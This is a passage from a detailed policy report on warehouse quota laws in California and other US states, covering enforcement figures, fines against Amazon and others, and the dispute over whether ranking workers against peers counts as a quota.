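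Retailers objected that a bill about Amazon would affect other employers too. In *ALERT* (2021), the Retail Industry Leaders Association complained of "vast new legal liability" for any employer with a distribution center. In *AB 701 as amended 8/26/21*, McCarthy (2021) warned on behalf of the California Retailers Association that every new section would support a separate PAGA claim, that the bathroom rule was potentially open-ended, and that higher costs would raise prices and push jobs to other states. The trade publication FreightWaves reported a common complaint that employers often find it cheaper to settle employee lawsuits than to fight them.

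The Chamber mainly argued that the bill was unnecessary. It said an employer whose quota denied people their breaks was already breaking the law. It also said employers had no reason to set such quotas, because injuries raise insurance costs and, by one estimate it cited, replacing a worker costs about a third of that worker's annual pay. According to the Chamber, employers generally set targets from the past performance of most of their workforce, so as a matter of mathematics the targets "inherently include" the average time needed for safety.

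The calculation works only if the workers in the sample took their breaks and followed the safety rules. If they skipped restroom trips to keep up, the next target is based on speeds that make it harder for others to take those trips. In response to the argument about incentives, the committee's staff cited the rise in Amazon's injury rate and suggested that the company might have decided that injuries cost less than slower delivery. The Chamber's claim that much of the conduct was already illegal was stronger. AB 701 mainly added ways for workers to discover such conduct and get the quota suspended.

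Employers also said their systems might be unable to exclude safety time from a worker's figures. The staff thought this supported the bill, since such a system would penalize people for working safely.

The Senate passed the bill 26 to 11 on September 8, and the Assembly approved the final text 52 to 19 the next day, according to Plural's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), a legislative tracking page. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 22. In *Governor Newsom Signs Nation-Leading Legislation Expanding Protections for Warehouse Workers* (2021), the California Governor's Office emphasized the commissioner's power to issue citations and to use workers' compensation data to find dangerous warehouses.

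### What the law left hidden

AB 701 requires employers to tell workers their quota and the penalties for missing it, and gives workers access to their own recent work speeds. Its limits on quotas apply whether or not anyone asks for this information, but an inspector would usually need a complaint or a high injury rate to know which warehouses to check.

AB 701 does not require employers to explain how they set quotas. A worker told to pack 200 items an hour has no right to learn whether the employer based that number on an engineer's time study, speeds over the previous five weeks or a machine-learning model. American unions had won access to this kind of evidence decades earlier, as in the Fafnir case. The Chamber told lawmakers in general terms how its members set their targets, but the law did not require employers to tell workers the same.

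Workers also have no right to see their co-workers' speeds, even as averages, so the 90 days of data are of little use to anyone judged against their peers.

AB 701 also does not require employers to offer an internal appeal. A worker who thinks a warning is wrong can complain to the Labor Commissioner or go to court.

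## First enforcement in California and the laws of New York, Minnesota and Washington, 2022 to 2024

California's Labor Commissioner spent most of AB 701's first year working out which employers it covered and asking them for their quotas. The first fines came around September 2023, about 20 months after the law took effect. By then New York and Minnesota had quota laws that gave workers more data than AB 701 did. Washington's law followed in July 2024.

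### Letters, visits and complaints in 2022

The fullest account of that year is the *AB 701 Legislative Report*, which the law required from the California Labor Commissioner's Office. The office had no list of covered warehouses, so it built one from state employment records, Cal/OSHA's injury data and the complaints it had received. It found 1,105 employers that were probably large enough to be covered.

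In September and October 2022 it wrote to all of them asking for copies of the quota descriptions they were supposed to have given workers by the end of January. Employers who thought they were exempt instead had to say whether their workers had to keep up a certain speed, finish a task within a set time, or complete tasks "as calculated by computer", and whether workers could be disciplined for failing. These were sensible questions, since a company that rated its workers by software might sincerely believe it had no quotas.

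Only 361 employers replied, just under a third. Investigators then began visiting the other 744. By December 22 they had visited 654 and issued 550 formal requests for documents.

These figures do not measure compliance. A reply could contain a proper quota description, a poor one or a claim that the law did not apply, and the office was still reading the replies when it reported. Some of the employers who did not reply may not have been covered by the law. Investigators did not request documents from 104 of the 654 employers they visited, for reasons such as the business having closed or not being a warehouse, so as many as one in six may not have belonged on the list.

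The figures for complaints are harder still to interpret. By December 19 the office had received 168 reports of violations:

| Allegation | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Quota prevents compliance with safety standards | 93 |
| Quota prevents use of the bathroom | 87 |
| Quota prevents meal breaks | 75 |
| Employer did not provide a quota description | 68 |

Reports contained about two allegations each on average. Anyone can file a report, so some may have come from advocates or relatives. The office did not give the number of employers involved.

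The 68 reports of missing descriptions are a minimum count for that violation, because the other 100 people may have received a description or may not have known that they were entitled to one. The total is also small. If all 1,105 employers were covered, they had at least 110,000 workers, so the office received at most about 1.5 reports for every 1,000 workers. Most quotas may have been lawful, but it is at least as likely that few workers had heard of the law. The office listed only modest outreach to workers: two resource fairs, a training session with the Warehouse Worker Resource Center and the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor, and a talk to 100 students in Moreno Valley.

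Only two people had filed retaliation complaints by December 21. That number doesn't show whether workers could ask for their speed data without losing their jobs, because nobody counted the requests, AB 701's main tool for individual workers, in the law's first year. Workers send them to the employer, and the state would normally hear of one only if the employer refused and the worker claimed the $750 penalty. The office published no number for those claims.

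The legislature had also asked for data on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates. The office finished its list of these warehouses in November 2022, too late to collect the data. It was conducting two in-depth investigations of major employers and reported no fines.

### Later figures and the first fines

At a press conference in June 2024, Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower said that her office had made nearly 100 site visits since 2022, according to CalMatters (2024), a California news site. The office had earlier reported 654 visits for 2022 alone. García-Brower may have been counting only full inspections. CalMatters had requested the enforcement records in January and was still waiting for them.

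García-Brower also spoke of "overwhelming compliance" by many of the employers and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices because of the office's investigations. If at least half of the 1,105 employers were covered, they had at least 55,000 workers, and the investigations directly helped less than a tenth of those workers. Others may have received notices because their employers complied on their own or after the letter arrived. The share of covered workers who had a written quota is unknown.

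The office let employers correct their practices before fining them, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so fines are a poor guide to how common violations were. An employer that had ignored the law for two years could avoid a citation by sending out notices when the investigator called.

The office had cited five employers by June 2024. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center put their penalties at $7.8 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses* (2024). Amazon, which appealed, accounted for $5.9 million, and the penalties for the other four averaged about $475,000. CalMatters identified two of those four as the food distributor Sysco, cited for a warehouse in Riverside, and the discount retailer Dollar General, cited for one in Lebec.

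The size of the fines depends on how the office counts violations. It fined Amazon $100 per violation and found tens of thousands of violations, according to Athrappully (2024). At that rate, the $1.9 million in fines on the other four employers would represent about 19,000 violations.

Athrappully reported that all five citations were for failing to give workers written descriptions of their quotas. This was the least common of the four allegations in the 2022 complaints, and more people had complained about unsafe quotas or having no time for the bathroom. But a missing document is much easier to prove. To show that a quota leaves no time for restroom trips, an investigator has to know the quota, how fast people can safely work and how long the trips take. If the employer has never stated the quota, the investigator can't start the calculation, so it made sense to pursue the notices first.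 As a result, the state's early fines did not test AB 701's limits on work speed.

### The laws of New York, Minnesota and Washington

New York's governor signed the Warehouse Worker Protection Act in December 2022, and lawmakers amended it in March 2023, before it took effect, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act Requires Covered Employers to Disclose Quotas* (2023). Minnesota and Washington passed their laws in 2023, and Oregon has a similar one. All four are based heavily on AB 701.

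| | California | New York | Minnesota | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | January 2022 | June 2023 | August 2023 | July 2024 |
| Employers covered | 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 in the state | Same as California | 250 at one warehouse or 1,000 in the state | More than 100 at one warehouse or more than 1,000 in the state |
| A quota must leave time for | Meals, rest, restroom, safety rules | Meals, rest, restroom | Meals, rest, prayer, restroom, safety rules | Rest, restroom, fetching safety equipment, required tasks such as clocking in |
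| Enforced by | Labor Commissioner | Labor commissioner | State workplace safety agency | Two divisions of the labor department |

The first three laws to take effect differ most in what they let a worker see and do:

| | California | New York | Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of a quota | A required speed, number of tasks or amount of material, with possible discipline for missing it | California's, plus the sorting of time into working and not working, if missing a standard "or recommendation" may affect the job | A required speed, number of tasks, amount of material or limit on errors, for a person or a group; also the sorting of time, if missing a standard may affect the job |
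| Notice | At hire | At hire and within two business days of a change | At hire and at least one working day before an increase; must include how the employer measures the quota |
| Language | No rule | English and the worker's primary language | Plain language, in the worker's primary language |
| Who can request 90 days of their own data | Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule | Workers who believe a quota led to discipline or cost them a break or restroom trip | Any worker |
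| Aggregated data on similar workers | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Deadline for the employer | 21 days | 14 days | Four business days |
| Limit on requests | One for former workers | One for former workers | Four a year |
| Handed over at discipline or dismissal | Nothing | The quota that applied | 90 days of the worker's own data |
| Penalties | $100 per violation in the Amazon case; $750 for withholding data | Up to $1,000, then $2,000, then $3,000 for repeat violations | Fines under the state's workplace safety law |
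| Right to sue | For a court order and legal costs; separately for civil penalties under PAGA | None | For damages, a court order, reinstatement with back pay and legal costs, within one year |

New York's law was stronger when the governor signed it. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S00851* (2023), prints the deleted passages in brackets. Originally, any current worker could have requested their own speed data and six months of aggregated data at any time, without giving a reason. Employers would have had two business days to supply the quota and seven to supply the data. The law would also have covered employers with 500 workers in the state instead of 1,000. An employer accused of retaliation would have needed "clear and convincing evidence" that it had acted for some other reason, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that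 represents employers, considered the amended law diluted but still "a sea change" for them.

The most important loss was probably the right to ask without a reason. Under the original law, a worker could have checked each month how they compared with colleagues, before any warning. Workers now need to believe that something has already gone wrong. That requirement is easy to meet under the version in force, in New York Legislature's *Labor Law Section 785*, because a worker's belief is enough and the employer cannot demand proof of it, but it still makes the request look like an accusation.

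New York and Minnesota also copied AB 701's apparent drafting mistake of leaving bathroom use out of the ban on disciplining workers for missing a quota. The ban in *New York § 782* covers meal and rest periods and undisclosed quotas, and Minnesota's covers meal, rest and prayer periods and safety standards. The Teamsters' *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act*, a union guide, nevertheless tells workers that employers can't discipline them for missing a quota that prevents bathroom breaks. A court would probably agree, because it would make little sense to outlaw a quota and still let an employer fire people for missing it, but a worker might have to litigate the point.

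Washington's law counts more activities as necessary time. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota standards*, a guide for workers, lists the walk to the break room as well as the restroom, time to get tools and safety equipment, and anything else the employer requires for the job. If clocking in and fetching equipment take 15 minutes of a shift, the employer can't set the day's quota as though workers spent those minutes packing. Employers must also pay extra for missed breaks in some circumstances.

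### Which differences help a worker contest a warning

Minnesota's rule on discipline is the most useful. The Minnesota Legislature's *Warehouse Distribution Worker Safety* requires an employer that disciplines someone for missing a quota, or dismisses anyone for any reason, to give that person their last 90 days of data at the same time. The worker doesn't need to know about the law or risk annoying a manager by asking, and gets the data while they can still remember the shifts in question. In California, a worker who asks on the day of a warning may wait three weeks.

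The rule defines discipline as formal written action and excludes conversations about improving performance, so a manager can coach a worker about speed several times without handing over any data. The worker gets the data with the first written warning, when they may have only one or two chances left.

Unlike AB 701, Minnesota's law also requires employers to describe how they measure each quota, including any limit on time that the system classes as not working. This would help with the kind of confusion that Amazon's changing definitions of idle time created. An employer that gave a limit of 30 minutes in its notice would also have to say which gaps counted toward it. Of the three laws, Minnesota's comes closest to requiring an explanation, but employers have to explain only the general rule, not their reasons for a particular warning.

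Aggregated data matter most to workers whom the employer ranks against each other, but the data required by the Minnesota and New York laws may not be enough to check a ranking. Both laws define the data as a compilation for multiple employees "in summary form" that does not identify anyone. An employer could probably comply with a single average. Suppose that the average picker handles 100 items an hour and a worker who manages 80 gets a warning for being in the slowest 5 percent. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 items, only about 2 percent of pickers are slower than 80 and the warning is correct. If the standard deviation is 20, about 16 percent are slower and the warning is wrong. The average is the same in both cases, so the worker can't use it to check the warning. A list of everyone's speeds with the names removed would be enough, and the definitions seem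 to allow one, but they leave the choice to the employer.

Neither law defines "similar" employees, so an employer could compare a picker who handles heavy items on the far side of the building to every picker on the site, or only to the few who do the same work.

The laws also differ in what workers can do once they have the data. A Minnesota worker can sue for damages and reinstatement with back pay. New York's law has civil and criminal penalties but no private right of action (Insurance Journal, 2023), so a worker there depends on the state to act. The penalties are also small unless the state counts a separate violation for each worker. The amending bill does not specify whether an employer that fails to notify 500 workers has committed one violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000, or 500.

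California falls between the two, because its workers can't sue for damages under AB 701 but employers have good reason to worry about PAGA suits. AB 701 lets employers correct violations first, but Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm, warned that for some violations PAGA allows only three corrections of the same problem in 12 months across all of a company's sites. A company with several warehouses could use those up quickly.

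Minnesota's law is weaker than the others on retaliation. It forbids employers to punish workers for requesting data, but it has no rebuttable presumption like California's and New York's, so a worker fired a week after a request has to prove that the request was the reason. The law also does not require employers to hear appeals, so a worker whose data show that a warning was a mistake has to persuade the manager who issued it or go to court.

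### Enforcement outside California

The workplace safety agency in Minnesota's Department of Labor and Industry enforces the state's quota law. The statute directs the state to enforce the rules on notices, data and high injury rates, but that list omits the limits on quotas that prevent breaks and the ban on discipline over undisclosed quotas. A worker who loses a job because of such a quota would apparently have to sue.

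Minnesota is stricter than California about warehouses with high injury rates. It must investigate a site whose rate is at least 30 percent above its industry's average, whereas California's commissioner may investigate at 50 percent above. The employer's safety committee must also meet every month until the rate has stayed below the threshold for two years. But the threshold depends heavily on how the site is classified. Based on figures in the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *MNOSHA Compliance*, updated in September 2024, it was 7.41 injuries per 100 full-time workers for general warehouses and 1.82 for online retailers. A site with a rate of 5 would therefore face a mandatory investigation if classified as an online retailer, but not if classified as a general warehouse.

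By February 2025, Minnesota had fined 15 warehouses $4,300 to $32,500 each, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Amazon's Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety* (2025), but most of the violations concerned ergonomics rather than quotas. A separate Minnesota law has required employers since January 2024 to have a written program for preventing muscle and joint injuries, and the warehouses had commonly failed to carry out the program, train people in it or put it in writing. That law applies to warehouses with at least 100 workers and the quota law to those with at least 250, so some of the 15 may not have been subject to the quota law.

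Minnesota fined Amazon, one of the 15, $10,500 in April 2024, partly for not giving workers a written quota. Amazon contested the citations (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2024). By July 2025 the state had not publicized any of the other cases, so other warehouses had little chance to learn from them.

The fines were also much lower than California's. Even if all 15 warehouses had paid the highest amount, the total would have been under $500,000, which is about the average California fine for the four employers other than Amazon. A company with 250 workers might reasonably decide that paying about $10,000 was cheaper than writing and translating a notice every time a quota rose.

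Workers in Washington have to figure out which division of the labor department to complain to. One handles missing notices and quotas that interfere with breaks, and another handles quotas that interfere with restroom use or safety equipment. A worker whose quota leaves no time for breaks or the restroom may need to contact both.

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries issued its first citations in spring 2025, against a Safeway grocery distribution center in Auburn. Investigators found that Safeway often tracked breaks, restroom trips and other movements "down to the minute" to enforce quotas that changed frequently, according to the department's *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025). Workers had not received the quotas in writing and did not get enough time for breaks or the restroom. Some also did heavy lifting that the department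 considered hazardous. The fine for all the violations was $26,700, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Issues Citations for Warehouse Quota, Safety Violations* (2025). That is small for a large grocery chain, but the inspectors examined how the quotas affected workers' breaks, which California's first five citations did not address.

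## Amazon's case that it has no fixed quotas, 2023 to 2026

California and Minnesota each cited Amazon in spring 2024 for failing to give warehouse workers their quotas in writing. Amazon appealed in both states, and its spokespeople said in both cases that the company has no fixed quotas because it judges workers against each other. If that argument succeeds, an employer could avoid most of a quota law's requirements by ranking workers instead of setting numerical targets. Neither appeal appears to have produced a published ruling by December 2026.

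### The California citations

Employees at two warehouses east of Los Angeles, ONT8 in Moreno Valley and ONT9 in Redlands, reported unfair quota practices in 2022, according to *California fines Amazon $5.9 million, saying it worked warehouse employees so hard* (Weber, 2024). The Labor Commissioner's office opened an investigation that September, with help from the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a sponsor of AB 701. CalMatters calculated that in 2023 Moreno Valley had 6.3 serious injuries per 100 workers and Redlands had 8.9, against an average of 4.8 for California warehouses. By that measure, only Redlands was above 1.5 times the average, the level at which AB 701 requires other agencies to alert the commissioner, so injury figures alone might have missed Moreno Valley, the larger site.

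Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower said that her office gave employers a chance to correct their practices but that Amazon "declined to engage", KQED reported. In May 2024 the office issued two citations. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* gives the number of violations at each site:

| Warehouse | Violations | Penalty at $100 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
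| ONT8, Moreno Valley | 46,697 | $4,669,700 |
| ONT9, Redlands | 12,320 | $1,232,000 |
| Total | 59,017 | $5,901,700 |

All 59,017 violations concern the same missing notice. The cited period ran from October 20, 2023 to March 9, 2024, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024). That is just over 20 weeks, or about 2,950 violations a week. KQED put the number of affected workers at nearly 3,000, so the Labor Commissioner's office probably counted one violation for each worker in each week without a notice. This also fits the penalty it used, section 2699(f) of the Labor Code, which is part of PAGA and sets a default of $100 per employee per pay period for a first violation. Counting by two-week periods would have required about 5,900 workers to reach the same total.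 The office has not published its calculation, so the weekly count is an inference.

Counting this way made the fine about $2,000 per worker. Employers had to give existing workers their notices by January 31, 2022, about 110 weeks before the cited period ended. The same weekly penalty over all of those weeks would have totaled more than $32 million, although time limits on penalties would probably have ruled out part of that. The state did not explain why it chose the last 20 weeks.

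The fine was still the largest under AB 701. The state had fined Sysco $318,000 and Dollar General $1.3 million the previous autumn, according to a Washington Post article republished by Maine's Sun Journal. Amazon's revenue in 2023 was $574 billion, so its fine equaled between five and six minutes of sales.

### The Minnesota citations

Minnesota's inspectors visited Amazon's warehouse in Shakopee, near Minneapolis, between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that workers had to meet a quota for "selecting, stowing and packaging products" but had not received it in writing beforehand. The penalty for this was $4,200 of a $10,500 total, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2024). The rest was for ergonomic hazards.

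Minnesota treated the missing notice as one violation for the whole site. About 2,500 people worked there in 2025, so the penalty came to less than $2 per worker, roughly a thousandth of California's per-worker penalty. Even the maximum for a serious violation, $15,625, would have been about $6 per worker. How a state counts violations can affect the total penalty more than the amount its statute sets for each one.

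Amazon's appeal also postponed the correction. The department gave Amazon until May 17, 2024 to supply the notices, but an employer that contests a citation within 20 days doesn't have to correct the violation or pay until the case ends. In July 2025 Amazon was still appealing, and a spokesperson denied to The Minnesota Star Tribune that the company judged workers on a fixed quota system. SafetyRecord's page *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC*, which republishes federal enforcement data, still listed the inspection as open in spring 2026.

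By then Minnesota had inspected Shakopee again. SafetyRecord lists this inspection, opened in April 2025, with $19,600 in penalties. Most of that was for violations of the state's ergonomics law, but $4,200 was again for the quota notice. The department classified the new violation as "serious" rather than "repeat", which has a maximum penalty ten times higher. Regulators generally need a final decision on the first violation before they can call the next one a repeat, so the pending appeal has probably limited the penalty Amazon could face.

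A contested case in Minnesota can end in a settlement, a review board's decision on agreed facts, or a hearing before an administrative law judge, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. Workers can join a hearing as parties by giving at least 45 days' notice, and could then describe how managers used the ranking. A settlement would close the case without a ruling on whether a ranking is a quota.

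Even less is public about the California appeal. In June 2024, Amazon was waiting for a hearing, and CalMatters expected the appeals to take years.

### Whether a ranking is a quota

Amazon spokesperson Maureen Lynch Vogel said in response to the California fines, "The truth is, we don't have fixed quotas." She said Amazon evaluates individuals "over a long period of time" and relative to the whole site's performance. She told CalMatters that the company also considers the number of orders and the staffing level, in "a very intricate process".

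Amazon has not published its legal argument, but these statements correspond to two parts of the definition of a quota in section 2100: the "specified productivity speed" and the "defined time period", which can be no longer than a shift. Suppose an employer averages each worker's speed over a week and disciplines the slowest 5 percent. The speed needed to avoid discipline isn't known until the week ends, and the week is several shifts long, so the workers would have no quota under this definition.

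The rule on notices also helps Amazon. Under section 2101, the written description must state how many tasks or how much material is required. An employer that ranks workers does not know that number until the week is over, so it may be unable to write a valid notice if a ranking counts as a quota. Because section 2102 forbids discipline for missing an undisclosed quota, the state's reading would come close to banning discipline based on rankings. Amazon could argue that legislators would have written such a ban if they had wanted one, as Connecticut's legislators later did for standards based solely on ranking.

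Amazon also says its approach is fair. In its response to the Senate HELP Committee's 2024 investigation, Amazon wrote that its expectations depend on what a site's team is achieving "in any given week", adjusted for factors such as the season, and that it asks only for what the vast majority already manage. It also pointed to a Washington state case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, threw out safety citations and ruled that regulators had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. That case was about safety, though, and an employer can break a notice rule even if its pace of work is safe.

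The commissioner's office replied that AB 701 defines a quota as work that a person must perform "at a specified speed or the worker suffers discipline." In this paraphrase, the office left out the time limit and assumed that a ranking specifies a speed, which is the point in dispute. The commissioner's argument about the law's purpose is stronger. García-Brower called Amazon's peer-to-peer system "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent. Gonzalez wrote AB 701 largely in response to Amazon, and under Amazon's reading, the law's notice rule would not cover the way the company says it evaluates workers.

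The text supports the state's case more than that paraphrase does. The department's 2022 guidance counts clearing a whole conveyor belt, or all of a day's incoming stock, as a quota. The employer doesn't have to announce a number in either case, and workers may not know the amount of stock until it arrives. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries also tells workers that a standard can be a quota even if it isn't called one, and that it can apply to a team or an aggregate. These examples don't fully answer Amazon's argument, because workers can see the belt and the stock but not how fast everyone else on the site is working.

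The time limit may be a weaker defense than it looks. Section 2100 defines the period as a "unit of time measurement" and gives hours, minutes and seconds as examples. Amazon measures speed in items per hour, and averaging that speed over a week doesn't change the unit.

The case may depend less on the definition of a quota than on what happened in the warehouses. Carrie Stone, who worked at ONT8, said at the state's press conference that a manager had written her up for missing the rate by 1 percent, and that "I didn't even know what the target was for the day." If her account is accurate, someone had a numerical target for a single day. The Senate HELP Committee also concluded that Amazon imposes speed requirements, commonly called rates, contrary to its public claims. Amazon objected that the committee had interviewed only 135 of its more than 800,000 US workers. That is a good objection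 to conclusions about what most workers experience, but a few reliable documents or witnesses would be enough to establish that a warehouse had a target.

Amazon denies having "fixed" quotas, but California's definition of a quota doesn't use that word. A target that changes every Monday isn't fixed, yet the employer has specified it by the time the shift starts. Amazon would therefore need to show that it disciplines workers only by rank. If managers also hold workers to announced rates, those rates are quotas, whether or not the ranking counts as one.

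Minnesota has an easier argument about idle time. Its law also covers dividing a worker's time into working and not working, when missing a standard may affect the worker's job. Amazon has limited idle time to set numbers of minutes, which are fixed even if it compares workers with their peers. But the 2024 citation was for the quota on selecting, stowing and packaging, which Amazon can more plausibly describe as relative.

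Besides the fines, Amazon could face challenges to past discipline if a ranking is a quota, because workers could argue that the company never disclosed the standard. The limits on quotas that interfere with breaks would also apply. Other states have copied much of California's definition, so the outcome could affect Amazon there too.

### Why employers rank workers, and why they hide the cutoff

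There is a respectable economic case for judging workers against their peers. A picker's speed depends partly on effort, partly on conditions that affect everyone, such as a faulty conveyor or a week of bulky orders, and partly on individual luck:

speed = own effort + shared conditions + own luck

Subtracting the group's average removes the shared conditions:

speed − group average = (own effort − average effort) + (own luck − average luck)

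If a software fault slowed every picker by 15 items an hour, many would miss a fixed quota of 90, including someone who dropped from their usual 100 to 85, but the pickers' ranking against one another would not change.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that comparing workers is useful to an employer only because co-workers' results provide information about shared conditions, and that competition by itself adds nothing. A ranking therefore does not protect a picker who gets a bad route while everyone else has a normal day.

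Amazon's long evaluation period does reduce the effect of luck on a worker's average speed. If luck typically moves a picker's speed by 10 items an hour in a shift, and each shift's luck is independent, the typical swing in the average falls to 5 items an hour over four shifts and to about 2 over twenty. But averaging doesn't help someone whom the software sends to slow aisles every day. The length of the period is also unclear. Lynch Vogel called it long, but Amazon told the Senate committee that it compares workers one week at a time, which is usually four shifts for someone who works ten-hour shifts.

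*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) shows that pay based on rank can produce the same effort as pay based on output, and can be cheaper when it is easier to see who did better than to measure by how much. That advantage hardly applies to a warehouse, where the scanner counts every item. Firms in the model also compete for workers and must pay enough to make the effort worthwhile. AB 701's sponsors said many warehouse workers had no other job options, and an employer whose workers have no alternatives can get the extra speed without paying for it. If new hires compete with pickers who have five years' experience, the employer also needs handicaps or separate groups to make the contest fair.

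*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005), a field study of fruit pickers on a British farm, found that relative pay can backfire even for the employer. The farm at first paid workers according to how their output compared with that day's average, so each picker's extra speed lowered everyone else's pay. When it switched to ordinary piece rates, productivity rose by at least 50 percent. Under the relative scheme, the pickers had held back to avoid hurting each other, especially when they worked alongside friends, and only where they could see one another work. Amazon's workstations are spaced apart and its workers have little time to talk, so this kind of restraint is much less likely there.

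Employers have a separate argument for keeping the details of a standard secret. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks and knows better than the employer which is easier. A worker who knows exactly how much each task counts puts too much effort into one. If the employer keeps the weights uncertain, the worker spreads effort more evenly but bears more risk. Secrecy works best when the employer badly needs both tasks done.

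A warehouse has this problem, because a picker who knows that only speed counts may neglect accuracy and safety. But the model justifies less secrecy than Amazon's workers described. The worker in the model knows which tasks count and that the weights are uncertain, while Stone didn't know the target for the main thing Amazon measured.

Hiding the cutoff also stops workers from slowing down once they are safely above it. A picker who works at 110 items an hour might ease off to 90 if she knew that 80 was enough. Without knowing, she will probably keep going at 110 and may skip a restroom trip to be sure. Employers benefit from this, but García-Brower described the same effect as the harm, saying that undisclosed quotas put workers under more pressure to work faster and can force them to skip breaks.

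### What happens when everyone speeds up

This invented example illustrates the difference between a ranking and a fixed quota. A warehouse has 100 pickers and warns the slowest five each week. In the first week, those five pick 70 to 78 items an hour, while the sixth slowest picks 80 and gets no warning. The next week, everyone works 10 percent faster.

| Picker | First week | Second week | Ranking, second week | Fixed quota of 80, second week |
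| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowest | 70 | 77 | Warning | Warning |
| 2nd slowest | 72 | 79.2 | Warning | Warning |
| 3rd slowest | 74 | 81.4 | Warning | Safe |
| 4th slowest | 76 | 83.6 | Warning | Safe |
| 5th slowest | 78 | 85.8 | Warning | Safe |
| 6th slowest | 80 | 88 | Safe | Safe |

In the first week, the warehouse warns the same five pickers under either system. In the second week, it warns two pickers under the fixed quota but still warns five under the ranking. Under the ranking, the fifth-slowest picker gets a warning even though they are working well above the speed that was safe a week earlier. The employer gets 10 percent more output and can truthfully say that 95 percent of its workers met expectations in each week.

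If the fifth-slowest picker alone had sped up, to 85.8, the warehouse would have warned the picker at 80 instead, even though that picker had not slowed down. Working faster can therefore protect any one picker, but it can't reduce the number who are warned. The cutoff can also rise without anyone speeding up. If the five slowest leave and faster people replace them, pickers who used to be safe become the new bottom five.

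A floor like the one in Amazon's 2020 document, which spared anyone above half the expected rate from warnings, would change this result. If the expected rate in the example were 90, the floor would be 45, and none of the five would get a warning in either week. Amazon workers would therefore find it especially useful to know whether the company kept this limit.

### What a notice would have to contain

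For a fixed quota, an employer can write a useful notice in a sentence, such as "100 items an hour, with a written warning for missing it." For a ranking, a worker would need to know:

- the peer group, meaning whose speeds the employer compares, by job, building and shift, and whether new hires are included
- the period, including when it starts and ends
- the adjustments for the season, order volume, staffing, equipment faults and difficult routes
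- the last cutoff, in items per hour, and preferably those of the previous ten or so periods
- their own speed and position so far, while there is still time to improve
- the consequence of finishing below the cutoff, including how warnings add up and whether any floor applies

Amazon says employees can see their own performance at any time and ask a manager if they have trouble finding it, which covers part of the fifth item. But a picker who sees a speed of 78 on a kiosk can't tell whether it is a problem without knowing the cutoff. The disclosures AB 701 lists, a number of tasks and a penalty, don't describe a ranking well. Minnesota's requirement that employers describe how they measure each quota would work better, if a ranking counts as a quota.

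Privacy is a modest obstacle to disclosing the cutoff. This number reveals roughly how fast one person works, and colleagues in a group of eight might guess who that is, but the employer could report a rounded figure or an average over a longer period.

Even a complete notice could not guarantee that a picker who sped up by a given amount would pass. After the first week in the example, the employer could correctly tell the picker at 78 that 81 would have been enough that week if everyone else had worked at the same speed. If the other pickers get similar notices and speed up, 81 will not be enough the next week. Past cutoffs would give some idea of a safe margin. Someone who stays 10 items above a cutoff that has never moved by more than 3 is probably safe. But as long as the employer warns the slowest five, notices can change which pickers get warned but can't reduce the number.

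An employer could make the promise true by announcing the cutoff before the week starts and allowing it to fall but not rise. If the warehouse announces 80 and a software fault slows the whole group by 15 percent, the cutoff drops to 68. This still protects workers from shared slowdowns, which is the main economic argument for ranking them. If everyone speeds up by 10 percent, the cutoff stays at 80 and the warehouse warns two people. The employer could no longer raise the standard in an easy week, and workers who could coordinate might slow down together to lower it, as the fruit pickers did. It would also be much harder to argue that AB 701 doesn't cover the cutoff, because the employer would have specified a speed in advance.

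## New definitions of a quota and bills that failed, 2024 to 2026

Legislators could settle whether a ranking is a quota without waiting for the courts to decide Amazon's appeals, as Connecticut did in March 2026. Its law counts rankings as quotas and bans standards based only on rankings. Oregon's law, in force since January 2025, and Rhode Island's, signed in June 2026, kept California's narrower approach. Illinois's governor vetoed a bill, and a federal bill expired without becoming law.

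### How Connecticut came to count rankings

Before California fined Amazon, the company denied that it had fixed quotas. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, quotes a spokesperson who made this denial when discussing New York's law and said Amazon considered "peer performance", among other things. By April 2024, a Connecticut bill treated ranking workers against each other as a quota, according to an analysis published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2024). That bill failed, and lawmakers considered several versions in 2025.

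One of them, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Protections for Workers and Enhancements to Workers' Rights* (2025), or SB 8, kept the ranking language. The House instead passed HB 6907, after an amendment removed ranking and time tracking from the definition of a quota, according to OLR (2025), the legislature's research office. The Senate never voted on that bill. In February 2026, legislative leaders put a version with the ranking language into SB 298, a 98-section emergency bill on subjects from school construction to elections.

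| | SB 8, 2025 | HB 6907 as amended, 2025 | SB 298, enacted 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers needed at one warehouse | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Ranking counts as a quota | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bans standards based solely on ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bans output standards shorter than a work day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for data | 5 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| State monitoring of injury rates | Yes | No | No |
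| Who can recover legal costs | Whoever wins | Whoever wins | The worker, if successful |

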